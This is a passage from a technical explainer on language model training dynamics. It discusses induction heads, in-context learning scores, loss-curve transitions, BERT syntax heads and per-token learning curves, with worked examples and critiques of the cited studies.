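| The same tasks, with no example sharing the test answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

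The in-context learning score and few-shot accuracy clearly diverged. When the matching answers were excluded from the examples, the two models began improving on the tasks at similar points in training, even though only one had gone through the phase change.

Reducing the training signal was not enough to produce this. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy. At step 5,000 its average validation loss was 2.70 nats, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for the HAPAX model. If the whole 1.09-nat gap between the ordinary and HAPAX models falls on the roughly 32% of tokens that HAPAX excludes, the gap is about 3.4 nats per excluded token. Repeated pairs build up as a text goes on, so this penalty should raise the average loss more at token 500 than at token 50, which would explain why the score gets worse.

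Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the score using only texts in which a model could copy neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts, the ordinary model's score didn't jump and did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's. The sudden rise in the usual score therefore comes from repeated text. This suggests fixing the score by computing it separately for tokens the model could copy and tokens it couldn't.

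Loss may also be a poor guide to when a model learns to copy. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports a surge in copying accuracy at 15 billion tokens, although the training loss had settled after about 5 billion. The surge came after around 38,000 steps in three models with different batch sizes, even though they had seen different numbers of tokens by then.

The HAPAX model's lead in the last row of the table doesn't show that HAPAX training makes a model better at learning tasks. If a task has only two possible answers and no example has the correct one, all five examples have the wrong one, so a model that copies labels will do worse than one that ignores them. On sentiment classification, excluding the right answer from the examples cut the ordinary model's accuracy from 64.6% to 2.7%, which shows how much it relied on copying labels. Both models also had low accuracy on many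 tasks (in translation, the ordinary model averaged 4.3% and the HAPAX model 6.1%), so the experiment tested fairly weak few-shot learners.

Defenders can point to a stricter version of the experiment, which also left out near-matches, such as "National" with and without a leading space, and so ignored 52.5% of tokens. Few-shot accuracy with standard prompts fell to 10.9%. The milder version may have left enough copying in place to support the tasks. Şahin and colleagues instead think the stricter rule discarded useful training signal unrelated to copying, and translation did improve under it, to 7.9%. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

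The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary models learn tasks the way the HAPAX model did. They may still rely on induction when it isn't suppressed. Removing just two previous-token heads, which perform the first step of the induction circuit, brought the ordinary model's few-shot accuracy close to zero. The HAPAX model's accuracy declined more gradually as the researchers removed such heads. But previous-token heads probably have other uses, such as assembling words from several tokens, so this doesn't establish that the ordinary model needed induction. The HAPAX experiment is still strong evidence against the claim that few-shot learning requires the phase change. Additional runs with other seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends.

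### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that a model can lose in-context learning while its training loss continues to fall. They trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight characters with their labels, followed by a ninth whose label the model had to predict. Each type of character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed either by using the label of a matching character in the sequence or by memorizing the labels in its parameters.

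For testing, Singh and colleagues assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so memorized labels were useless and chance accuracy was 50%. Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then declined as the model came to rely on memorized labels. Most of their experiments ran for 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same settings did not show the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak.

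This experiment can't show whether few-shot accuracy and the in-context learning score rise and fall together. Each sequence has only 17 elements, and the loss covers only the final label, so there is no loss at token 50 or 500 to compare. In-context accuracy declined while the training loss kept falling, so a falling loss doesn't guarantee that a model has kept an ability.

The effect appeared at every depth they tried, and also when they replaced the characters with token embeddings from LLaMA language models. It depended heavily on the data. With more types of character, each one came up less often and in-context learning faded more slowly. Making some types moderately more common than others delayed the peak and softened the decline, but an extreme imbalance prevented in-context learning from appearing. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, seemed to stop the fading.

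A defender can reply that natural text keeps introducing new names and combinations of words, so memorization can never fully replace looking back. The results with more types of character are consistent with that, and few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models rose throughout training. Individual heads do change, however. In Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model, many heads had high prefix-matching scores early in training that later fell. Şahin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Singh and other researchers found that competing strategies can reuse the same induction heads during training. A head's induction score can therefore fall because the head's role has changed, even if the model can still learn from its context.

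## Looking for a transition in the average loss curve

Induction heads show up as a bump in the average loss curve. Few other abilities are visible there, and some bumps are unrelated to abilities.

### The procedure

1. Set aside some text that the model will not train on, and score every checkpoint on exactly that text. The loss on training batches also depends on which texts happened to be in the batch.
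2. Plot the loss against the log of tokens seen. On a linear axis, a large model's phase change would take up only 1–2% of the width.
3. Compute the loss slope between neighbouring checkpoints, per unit of log tokens.
4. Find the point where the slope changes most.
5. Repeat all this for a model trained in the same way that cannot make the transition.

For step 4, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, define the break in a measurement *f* as the training step *t* that maximizes

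[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. If *f* is accuracy, this finds the start of a rise. If *f* is loss, it finds the end of a drop, and the researcher has to flip the sign to find the start. Suppose the loss is 6.0, 5.9, 5.8, 4.5, 3.2 and 3.1 nats at steps 10,000, 15,000 and so on up to 35,000. With Δ at 5,000, the expression is −1.2 at step 20,000, where the drop starts, and +1.2 at step 30,000, where it ends.

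Every curve has a largest bend, so finding it only identifies a candidate transition. The choice of axis can also create a bend. If the loss decays exponentially with training steps, it falls by less at every step, but with the step count on a log axis it looks flat, then steep, then flat again. A stricter test is whether the loss starts falling faster per step, which never happens in exponential or power-law decay. Olsson and colleagues report that this happens in their models only during the phase change.

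Researchers can also fit a formula to the whole curve. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, use a power law with one break:

*L*(*t*) = *a* + *b* *t*^(−*c*₀) × (1 + (*t*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*)

Here *a* is the loss that no amount of training removes, *b* sets the overall height, *d* is the step where the break occurs, and *f* is how gradual it is. The exponent of the power law is *c*₀ before the break and *c*₀ + *c*₁ after it. In six models of 14 million to 472 million parameters, the break came between steps 4,600 and 6,000. The loss fell more slowly after the break, when doubling the number of steps cut it by only about 0.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the largest. Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to gradients from different tokens that increasingly oppose each other. They found it in every model they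 report, so the most obvious bend in a loss curve may not mark a new ability.

Olsson and colleagues used their one-layer model for step 5 because it cannot form induction heads. Its loss curve has no bump, and the curves of the deeper small models first separate from it during the phase change. All the small models, including the one-layer one, also have a slight kink at training step 4,750, about halfway through training, because the researchers reduced weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) at that step. Without the one-layer model for comparison, someone might have mistaken the kink for a second transition.

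### Why most abilities don't show

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on an ability, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to 1 when the model acquires it. The average loss falls by 4/10,000, or 0.0004 nats.

If token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the mean over ten million tokens has a standard error of 3/√10,000,000, or about 0.001 nats, which is more than twice the size of the fall. If a researcher draws new text for each checkpoint, both means have this error, and the standard error of their difference is about 0.0013 nats.

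Scoring the same tokens at both checkpoints reduces the error because a token that is hard to predict at one checkpoint is usually hard at the next. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels most of the variation in difficulty and leaves the variation in how much each token's loss changed. If the correlation between the two sets of losses is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the per-token change is 3 × √(2(1 − *ρ*)).

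| Correlation between checkpoints | Standard deviation of the change (nats) | Standard error of the mean change | Size of the 0.0004 fall, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (different tokens) | 4.24 | 0.0013 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 0.0004 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.00013 | 3.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.13 | 0.00004 | 9.4 |

So with closely spaced checkpoints, even this tiny fall can be statistically significant. (The calculation treats tokens as independent. Tokens from the same document tend to be hard or easy together, so the true error is larger, and it is safer to compute it from document averages.)

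But the loss also falls as the model learns other things, and better measurement doesn't separate that fall from the ability's contribution. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the average loss falls by about 0.021 nats between steps 10,000 and 11,000, roughly fifty times the ability's contribution. Around step 100,000, it falls by only about 0.0004 nats over 1,000 steps, the same as the ability's contribution, so the ability would double the fall in that interval. A researcher might notice that if the curve were otherwise very steady.

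An ability that affects one token in 100 would lower the average loss by 0.04 nats, which would stand out even at step 10,000 if the drop happened within 1,000 steps. Copying can affect far more tokens, since Şahin and colleagues found that nearly a third of tokens complete a pair that has already appeared. Rarer abilities can develop just as abruptly without visibly changing the average loss curve. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that many such breakthroughs at different times add up to a smooth curve.

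### Loss slopes that swap order

Olsson and colleagues also compared loss slopes across model sizes and found that the slopes differ and that their order reverses at the phase change. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, by contrast, every model has the same slope at a given step, because size affects only the constant.

Their account of the direction is inconsistent. They first write that the loss falls more slowly in small models before the phase change and faster afterwards. But they then say it isn't surprising that small models learn faster early in training, which implies the opposite.

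Results from Mircea and colleagues favour the second version. They report the differences in loss between models of neighbouring sizes, which add up to the gap between their smallest and largest models:

| Training step | Gap between 14 million and 472 million parameters (nats) |
|---|---|
| 32 | 1.40 |
| 4,096 | 0.92 |
| 8,192 | 0.96 |
| End of training | 1.08 |

The large model gained its lead within the first 32 steps. The small model's loss then fell faster, narrowing the gap by about half a nat, but the small model fell behind again after the slowdown. The pattern holds for most pairs of neighbouring sizes, but the gap between the two largest models grew from the start. Nobody has shown that this slowdown is the same event as Olsson and colleagues' phase change, so the direction of their reversal is uncertain.

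A reversal is weak evidence of a new ability. Small models may run out of easy improvements sooner, and the slopes would then cross even if no new mechanism formed. Olsson and colleagues are struck mainly by the timing of the reversal, but the full-scale models have so few checkpoints that the timing is known only approximately.

### Syntax in masked language models

Chen and colleagues describe one of the few other cases where researchers have tied a visible drop in the average loss to a specific ability. They studied BERT, a masked language model. Such a model predicts hidden tokens in a passage (15% of the tokens here) from the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. The loss is the average over the hidden tokens.

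Some attention heads in BERT specialize in grammatical relations. When the model predicts "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". To measure this, the researchers used the attention weights to infer which word each word depends on, and compared the result with the correct grammatical analysis. They tested grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. The model gets a pair right if it scores the acceptable sentence higher.

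In all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and this drop contained two transitions. The attention-based score shot up at the start of the drop and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply soon after. Both transitions remained with continuous scores in place of accuracy, so the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues objected to does not explain them. They also appeared when the horizontal axis showed the overall magnitude of the model's parameters instead of training steps.

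The order of events suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention pattern, but the pattern could still be a side effect. Across seeds, models with more of it were not better at grammar. The researchers therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the loss that grows with the attention between grammatically related words, multiplied by a constant *λ*. A positive *λ* penalizes the pattern and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps (about 13 billion tokens), the averages over three seeds were:

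| Training | Loss on hidden tokens (nats) | BLiMP accuracy | Average score on GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Pattern penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pattern penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

(GLUE is a suite of language-understanding tasks, on which the researchers trained each model further before testing it.)

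When the pattern was penalized throughout training, neither break clearly appeared, and final BLiMP accuracy was lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar. This experiment gives stronger evidence than removing heads from a finished model, because it tests whether the pattern matters for learning the ability.

"Necessary" is still a little too strong. Guessing on BLiMP would give a score of 0.5, so the penalized model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's lead over chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models eventually find other ways to represent some of what the pattern provides. The penalty also did general damage, raising the loss by 0.25 nats and lowering the GLUE score. It discourages any attention between grammatically related words, which are often next to each other, so it could interfere with learning common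 phrases as well as grammar. Rewarding the pattern did not improve BLiMP accuracy.

The last row of the table suggests that the pattern can crowd out something useful early in training. But the gain was small, and it stopped being significant with longer training. The researchers also chose 3,000 steps because it gave the best loss of the durations they tried. When the pattern was penalized throughout training, the loss had an early break at around step 6,000. Ending the penalty during that break had a larger effect, producing the worst models on every measure.

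### False alarms

The break at step 6,000 falls within learning-rate warm-up, which lasted for the first 10,000 steps. The learning rate controls the size of each update, and during warm-up it rises gradually from near zero. As updates get larger, the loss can start to fall faster even if the model isn't learning a new kind of thing. The ordinary BERT models had the same warm-up, but the break in their loss curves came much later, which suggests that warm-up alone didn't cause the early break. The main drop began at step 20,000, well after warm-up ended.

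Olsson and colleagues' small models have a similar overlap. Warm-up lasts for the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the phase change starts at about 1 billion by one of their two estimates. The one-layer model is again the best evidence that warm-up doesn't cause the bump, because it has no bump. But warm-up could still affect when a transition happens. Mircea and colleagues found that the slowdown came at step 3,700 in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and at step 4,600 in the 7-billion one, although larger models generally slow down earlier. They think this is probably because the larger model's warm-up lasted 5,000 steps instead of 2,000.

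Changes in batch size are easy to overlook. In Olsson and colleagues' two largest models, the number of tokens per step increased at some point after 2.15 billion tokens, shortly before or during the phase change. The smaller full-scale models went through the same transition without that increase, so the increase can't be the general cause, but someone who had trained only the 13-billion-parameter model couldn't have ruled it out. An earlier transition also doesn't always mean a better run. Aoyama and colleagues found that, with contexts of 1,024 tokens, larger batches made induction heads form earlier, but the final validation loss improved only up to 64 sequences per batch and worsened beyond that.

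Near the end of training, developers usually lower the learning rate. The loss often falls faster when they do, because smaller updates stop the parameters from overshooting. This can look like a late breakthrough, and it will appear in every model on the same schedule. To check, a developer can go back to the checkpoint before the change and continue training at the old learning rate. If the drop disappears, the schedule was at least part of the cause. (The drop could still include a real ability that the high learning rate was holding back, so the developer should also test for the ability directly.)

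The same check works for a change in the mix of training data. Suppose a model's loss is 3 nats on prose and 1 nat on code. If developers raise the share of code from 10% to 30%, the average training loss falls from 2.8 to 2.4 nats without any change in the model. A fixed validation set prevents that jump, but the slope of its loss curve can still change, since the model will now improve faster on code and perhaps more slowly on prose. Plotting the validation loss separately for each kind of text helps with this.

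Sometimes the loss suddenly rises and then recovers. Olsson and colleagues saw one of these spikes in their six-layer model with MLPs and didn't know the cause. The recovery is steep, so a search for the start of a drop will probably pick out the top of the spike. The drop is evidence of a transition only if the loss then stays below the trend it was following before the spike, because a return to that trend only reverses the spike.

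Smoothing can make a spike in the loss look more like a real transition. Suppose a single training step has a loss 3 nats above its neighbours, and the plot shows the average of the last 100 steps. The smoothed curve rises by 0.03 nats, stays high for 100 steps, and then falls by 0.03 nats in one step. That fall is 75 times as large as the one caused by the ability in the earlier example. Smoothing also makes real transitions harder to recognise, because it turns an instant drop into a ramp 100 steps long. It is better to use smoothed curves only to find candidate transitions, and to date them using the raw values.

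Widely spaced checkpoints also limit how precisely a break can be dated. When there is no checkpoint at the required distance, Chen and colleagues estimate the missing loss from the checkpoints on either side. If they interpolate linearly, the curve can bend only at a checkpoint, however small Δ is. With checkpoints every 5,000 steps, a break dated to step 20,000 could have started almost anywhere between steps 15,000 and 25,000, and a schedule change at step 18,000 would be hard to rule out as the cause.

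## Following the loss of individual tokens

A rare ability that barely moves the average loss can greatly change the loss on the few tokens that depend on it. Researchers can therefore choose tokens in particular contexts, record the loss on each one throughout training, and take the step at the centre of the loss's main drop as the token's learning time.

### The procedure

1. Choose some text that the model will not train on, and mark the tokens to follow.
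2. Run every checkpoint on this text and save the loss on each marked token, which gives one loss curve per token.
3. Fit a simple curve to each token's losses, because the raw values are noisy.
4. Set aside the tokens whose loss never clearly falls, and read the learning times of the others from the fitted curves.
5. Group the tokens by learning time and check what the tokens in each group have in common.
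6. Repeat with another seed, to see whether the same tokens fall at the same time.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed a million tokens through five training runs of a 124-million-parameter model. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart by the end. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Many sudden rises and falls recurred too. Each run saw the data in a different order, so the texts in a particular batch can't explain this. Chang and colleagues infer that models can learn some things only after they have learned others. (It is a separate question how this fits with the widely varying emergence times that whole tasks can show across seeds.)

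The choice of curve in step 3 limits what a researcher can find. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022), for example, followed about 102,000 tokens from books through the training of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity and classified it as rising, falling or flat. Only about 60% of tokens met the criteria for any class. The checkpoints were mostly 4,000 to 20,000 steps apart, so the study could detect trends but couldn't tell a sudden drop from a slow one.

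Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, fitted lines to the losses of about 320,000 tokens. They started from a model of about a billion parameters that was already pre-trained, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text:

| Change in loss along the fitted line | Label | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by more than 0.2 nats | High to low | 26% |
| Rises by more than 0.2 nats | Low to high | 12% |
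| Smaller change, final loss at or below average | Low to low | 51% |
| Smaller change, final loss above average | High to high | 11% |

These shares would probably be quite different for a model trained from scratch, which has no tokens that it already predicts well. The labels can also mislead, as three invented tokens with six checkpoints each show:

| Losses (nats) | Change along the fitted line | Label |
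|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | −5.1 | High to low |
| 5, 4.2, 3.4, 2.6, 1.8, 1 | −4.0 | High to low |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 0 | High to high |

The first two tokens get the same label, though only one has a sudden drop. The model learned the third token and then lost it, but its label suggests that it was hard all along.

Chang and colleagues instead fitted curves made of 25 short segments, which can fall, rise and fall again. They defined a token's "age of acquisition" as the log of the step where its curve first gets halfway from chance to its lowest point. This definition works for any shape of curve, but it doesn't test whether the fall was sudden.

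### Fitting a sigmoid

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* fits each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again:

loss(*t*) = *c* + Δ × [1 − σ(*λ*(*t* − *τ*))], where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Here *t* is the training step, *c* is the loss after the drop, Δ is the size of the drop, *λ* is its sharpness, and *τ* is the learning time. The loss falls fastest at *τ*, by Δ*λ*/4 nats per step. It goes from 10% to 90% of the way down in about 4.4/*λ* steps, because σ is 0.1 at *z* = −2.2 and 0.9 at *z* = 2.2.

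Suppose a token's loss falls from 5 nats to 1, with a sharpness of 0.01 per step and a learning time of step 20,000. At its steepest, the loss falls by 4 × 0.01/4 = 0.01 nats per step, and the middle 80% of the drop takes about 440 steps. The loss would be 4.97 at step 19,500 and 1.03 at step 20,500, so nearly the whole drop would occur between checkpoints at those steps. If the transition were ten times sharper, the losses would be 5.00 and 1.00. Noise in a single token's loss can easily hide that difference of 0.03 nats, so checkpoints 1,000 steps apart (as in most of Pythia) are too far apart to distinguish a 440-step transition from a 44-step one.

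### How sudden drops add up to a smooth curve

To work out how drops at different times produce a smooth average, the paper separates the shape of a typical drop from the distribution of learning times. It calls the slope of one token's curve, plotted over time, a "learning pulse": a bump centred on *τ*. The researchers shift all the pulses so that their centres line up, and average them to get a shared pulse *g*. They then count the share of tokens, *p*(*τ*), with each learning time. If all the pulses have roughly the same shape, the rate at which the average loss falls is

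rate of fall at step *t* ≈ ∫ *p*(*τ*) × *g*(*t* − *τ*) d*τ*

This operation, a convolution, places a copy of the shared pulse at each learning time, scales it by the share of tokens learned at that time, and adds up the copies.

In a small example, we track the loss on 100 tokens over equal intervals of training. When the model learns a token, the loss on that token falls by 0.5 nats in the interval that contains its learning time and by 0.25 nats in each of the intervals before and after. The model learns eight tokens in interval 1, four in interval 2 and two in interval 3. During interval 2, the loss falls by 4 × 0.5 = 2 nats across the four tokens learned in that interval, by 8 × 0.25 = 2 nats across the eight earlier ones, and by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 nats across the two later ones. The total is 4.5 nats, so the average loss over the 100 tokens falls by 0.045 nats.

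The same reasoning can produce a power law. For example, every fourfold increase in training steps might halve the number of tokens the model has yet to learn. If the drops in loss are about the same size at all stages, the loss still to be removed also halves each time. This remaining loss follows a power law with an exponent of −0.5, although no single token's loss does. In the paper's real-text data, learning times had a long tail that roughly followed a power law.

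### The training runs

The paper reports more than 110 training runs, on models with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens, but no run combined the two maximums:

| What varied | Runs | Model size | Training tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step | 1 main run, plus 2 for comparison | 1.5 billion | 300 billion (main run) |
| Amount of data | 50 | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion |
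| Model size | 60 | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion |

Only the first row concerns when a model learns a token during training. In the other two rows, each point on a token's curve comes from a separately trained model, so the "learning time" is an amount of data or a model size. Those runs are closer to the emergence over scale that Wei and colleagues describe.

The 1.5-billion-parameter run also had an unusually long learning-rate warm-up, which lasted for the first 10% of training, or about 30 billion tokens. The phase change that Olsson and colleagues studied was over by about 5 billion tokens in their models. Some of the earliest learning times in this run may therefore partly reflect the rising learning rate.

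### Whether token losses really fall in steps

In all three sets of runs, the rate of fall rebuilt from *p* and *g* closely matched the measured rate. In four further tests on a model with 19 million parameters, using different data and tokenizers, the rebuilt rate accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in the measured rate. The decomposition therefore describes the average loss well, but these results are weaker evidence that individual tokens change in steps.

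A sigmoid fit assigns a learning time to every token, even one whose loss only fluctuates. The fit has four adjustable parameters per token, so the average of many fits can follow the average loss closely even if few tokens have a distinct transition. A sigmoid can also fit a gradual decline, because at low sharpness it is almost a straight line over the observed range. The paper gives no measure of fit for individual tokens. Its appendix shows 50 example curves, but the researchers picked tokens with a strong signal, which a sigmoid is most likely to appear to fit well.

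A fairer test would hide every fifth checkpoint, fit sigmoids, power laws and straight lines to the rest, and compare how well each type of curve predicts the hidden losses. The researchers have published the loss curves for a million tokens, so others could run this test.

The evidence for a shared pulse has a similar weakness. The average pulse in each of seven kinds of text, including mathematics and code, had almost exactly the same shape as the overall average (a cosine similarity of at least 0.999). But each average combines many pulses, which could differ widely. Lining up noisy curves at their main drop will also produce an average with a drop in the middle.

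The paper makes a stronger case with artificial data, whose difficulty the researchers could control. They trained a small model to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23, using the expression's length to set ten levels of difficulty. Only the final answer counted towards the loss. The model learned the short expressions first. When all ten levels were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. This supports the claim that the mix of easy and hard examples determines the shape of the average loss curve.

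For real text, the median drop in loss during one of these transitions was only 0.8 nats, which slightly more than doubles the model's probability for the token. A token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.023 has a learning time, even though the model will still almost never produce it.

### Tokens that a model forgets or never learns

The sigmoid fits allow Δ to be negative, so they can describe a loss that rises. But a single sigmoid can move in only one direction, so it can't describe a token that the model learns, forgets and learns again. Chang and colleagues looked at 269 tokens that had low final losses but were among the 5% that the model forgot most during training. For 92% of them, the fitted loss rose suddenly by more than 1.7 nats and later recovered.

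The sigmoid paper has a category for "unlearned" tokens but doesn't report what share of real tokens fall into it, or how many the model forgets. The nearest figure comes from the arithmetic data, where the researchers compared two runs with different mixes of difficulty. Of 10,000 test examples, 5,955 had learning times within the recorded range in both runs. In at least one run, the model learned each of the other 40% too early or too late to measure, or not at all. Among the 5,955, the order of learning was similar in the two runs (a correlation of 0.87) but varied more for examples learned late.

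A token's loss can rise even as the model improves. Chang and colleagues point out that a model can make better predictions overall while giving less probability to the token that happened to come next, as with the first "Mrs Potter" in the *Harry Potter* passage. The rise may also be temporary. Xia and colleagues selected tokens whose perplexity was rising in the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and found that, in larger models, the perplexity of these tokens rose and then fell. They looked for a shared property, such as part of speech or position, but found no obvious pattern.

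### Using learning times to change the training data

If learning times are meaningful, they should help developers choose training data. The sigmoid paper tested this by training a 290-million-parameter model and estimating learning times for a billion candidate tokens. It scored each text by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then restarted training from step 2,000 with more of the high-scoring texts and fewer of the low-scoring ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix. Training loss also fell faster, but it was on course to level off at a higher value, so the new mix might not stay better for long.

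In a second experiment, the researchers kept changing the mix of texts throughout training. They fitted a power law to the loss of each whole text and favoured the texts whose loss was predicted to fall most. Over 5 billion tokens, the speed-up settled at about 12%.

Using power laws for whole texts doesn't contradict the theory, because a text contains many tokens and the separate drops in their loss can add up to a smooth curve. But this experiment didn't fit sigmoids or estimate learning times, and it gained about as much as the first. A simpler explanation for both results could be that texts are useful when their loss is about to fall.

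In the arithmetic task, when the researchers resumed training at step 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000, extra examples helped most if their learning times were near the current step. Those with much earlier or later learning times did little, and sometimes hurt slightly. Raising the best-matched examples' share of the training mix by 10 percentage points let the model reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner. Learning times moved earlier, while the pulses stayed about as high as before. So, at least in this task, the order in which examples are learned in one run predicts which ones will be useful at a given stage of another.

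### Drops without a new ability

A token's loss can drop suddenly and by a large amount when the model learns only how often the token occurs. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives each token a probability of about 1/50,000, for a loss of 10.8 nats. If "the" makes up 5% of the text and the model learns only that, the loss on every "the" falls to 3.0 nats. Chang and colleagues observed this stage in their models after 100 steps, when 99.8% of the tokens they generated were "the", a comma or a full stop.

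Models then learn which words tend to follow which. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two architectures that are not transformers. At each checkpoint, they tried to predict the log-probability that the model gave to a word from three quantities:

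- how common the word is
- how often it follows the previous four words (its 5-gram probability)
- how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it

All the models went through the same three phases. The influence of word frequency rose first. It then declined while the influence of 5-gram probability grew, and finally both levelled off. At the peak of the frequency phase, the three quantities explained 86–98% of the variance in the log-probabilities. After the earliest steps (the first 32 in most models), these quantities always explained at least half of it.

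So a researcher who sees a token's loss fall should first suspect simple statistics. But the finding is correlational and doesn't show that models use these statistics to make their predictions, since a model that understood the text perfectly would also tend to give more probability to common phrases. And an ability that affects one token in 1,000 could develop entirely within the unexplained half. The share explained fell furthest in the largest Pythia models late in training, when they were doing better on standard tests than the smaller ones. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models had begun to use more complex cues.

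Frequency also strongly predicts some measures of learning time. In Chang and colleagues' data, a token's frequency alone explained 76% of the variance in age of acquisition, and adding five other properties raised this only to 78%. One reason may be that they define age of acquisition as the point where the loss has fallen halfway from chance to its minimum. For example, the loss on "Cairo" after "The capital of Egypt is" might fall from 10.8 nats, which is chance, to 6 when the model learns how common the word is, and much later from 6 to 2 when it learns the fact. The halfway point is 6.4 nats, so the age of acquisition would fall during the first drop. A sigmoid fitted only to later checkpoints would give the time of the second drop instead. Researchers therefore can't compare learning times from different studies without checking which drop each one measures.

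Age of acquisition can make a token look learned when it isn't. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that were among the earliest 1% by this measure and also very unlikely given the previous four words. For 96% of them, the loss never got more than 5% below chance. They still had an age of acquisition because any loss curve has a lowest point, and therefore a halfway mark. Step 4 of the procedure therefore sets aside tokens whose loss never clearly falls.

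### Choosing tokens to represent an ability

The most direct way to link tokens to an ability is to write texts in which the next token is predictable only with that ability. The answer to an arithmetic problem is one example, although the loss on wrong answers can fall too, as it did in Wei and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks. For instance, a model's loss on the "42" in "17 + 25 = 42" might fall from 7 nats to 3.6 while its average loss on wrong two-digit answers falls from 7 to 4.6. Then 2.4 nats of the improvement could come from learning that a two-digit number comes next. The quantity to track during training is the difference between the two losses, which here grows from 0 to 1.0 nat, making the right answer about 2.7 times as likely as a typical wrong one.

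For abilities that occur in ordinary text, researchers can select tokens with a rule, such as every token that completes a repeated pair, or shorten the context and see which predictions get worse. The sigmoid paper measures how much preceding text a model needs to recover 90% of its full-context performance on a token. On average, models learned tokens that needed more text later in training. Loss on tokens that need over 256 tokens of context is a reasonable indicator of long-range prediction in general, but it doesn't identify which ability the model uses.

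Whatever rule selects the tokens, the researcher also needs a comparison group with similar word frequencies and 5-gram probabilities that can be predicted without the ability. If the loss falls on both groups together, simple statistics probably explain the drop.

When nobody can write down a rule for selecting tokens, a second model can select them. Lin and colleagues trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text. They then calculated each token's excess loss, which is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of the reference model. If the model in training has a loss of 2.5 nats on a step in a proof and the reference model has a loss of 0.5, the excess is 2.0, so there is something to learn. For a random serial number, the losses might be 7.0 and 6.9, so the excess is only 0.1 even though both losses are high.

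Training only on the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss raised average few-shot accuracy on nine maths tests to 38.1%, compared with 21.6% for training on every token. This is good evidence that the selected tokens matter for mathematics, but they may also reflect the style of the reference model's training text, which included synthetic data from GPT models and could have resembled the tests. Lin and colleagues tried to relate the loss on selected tokens to test accuracy with a formula. As printed, the formula implies that accuracy rises with this loss, but they conclude the opposite, so its signs are probably swapped.

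Researchers can also group tokens with similar learning times and look for an ability that they share. This can suggest new candidate abilities, but a similar learning time is weak evidence of a shared ability on its own. If a million tokens were spread evenly over the gaps between 222 checkpoints, each gap would contain about 4,500 of them, and most would have nothing else in common. Predicting many tokens also requires several skills at once, so even a group of related tokens may not match a single ability.

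## Using parameter gradients to separate skills

Parameter gradients can help us tell whether the model learned two tokens for the same reason, which we can't tell from the learning times given by sigmoid fits. The gradients show which parameters would have to change to improve each prediction.

Take a model with two parameters. A training step adds 0.1 to the first and 0.2 to the second. For two tokens, multiplying each derivative by the change in that parameter gives:

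| Token | Gradient | Loss change from parameter 1 | Loss change from parameter 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0.5) | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| B | (0.5, −1) | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.15 |

The two loss curves fall by a similar amount, but token A improved because of the change in the first parameter and token B because of the change in the second. Each token would have improved more without the change that helped the other. The cosine similarity of their gradients (the dot product divided by the product of their lengths) is −0.65, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

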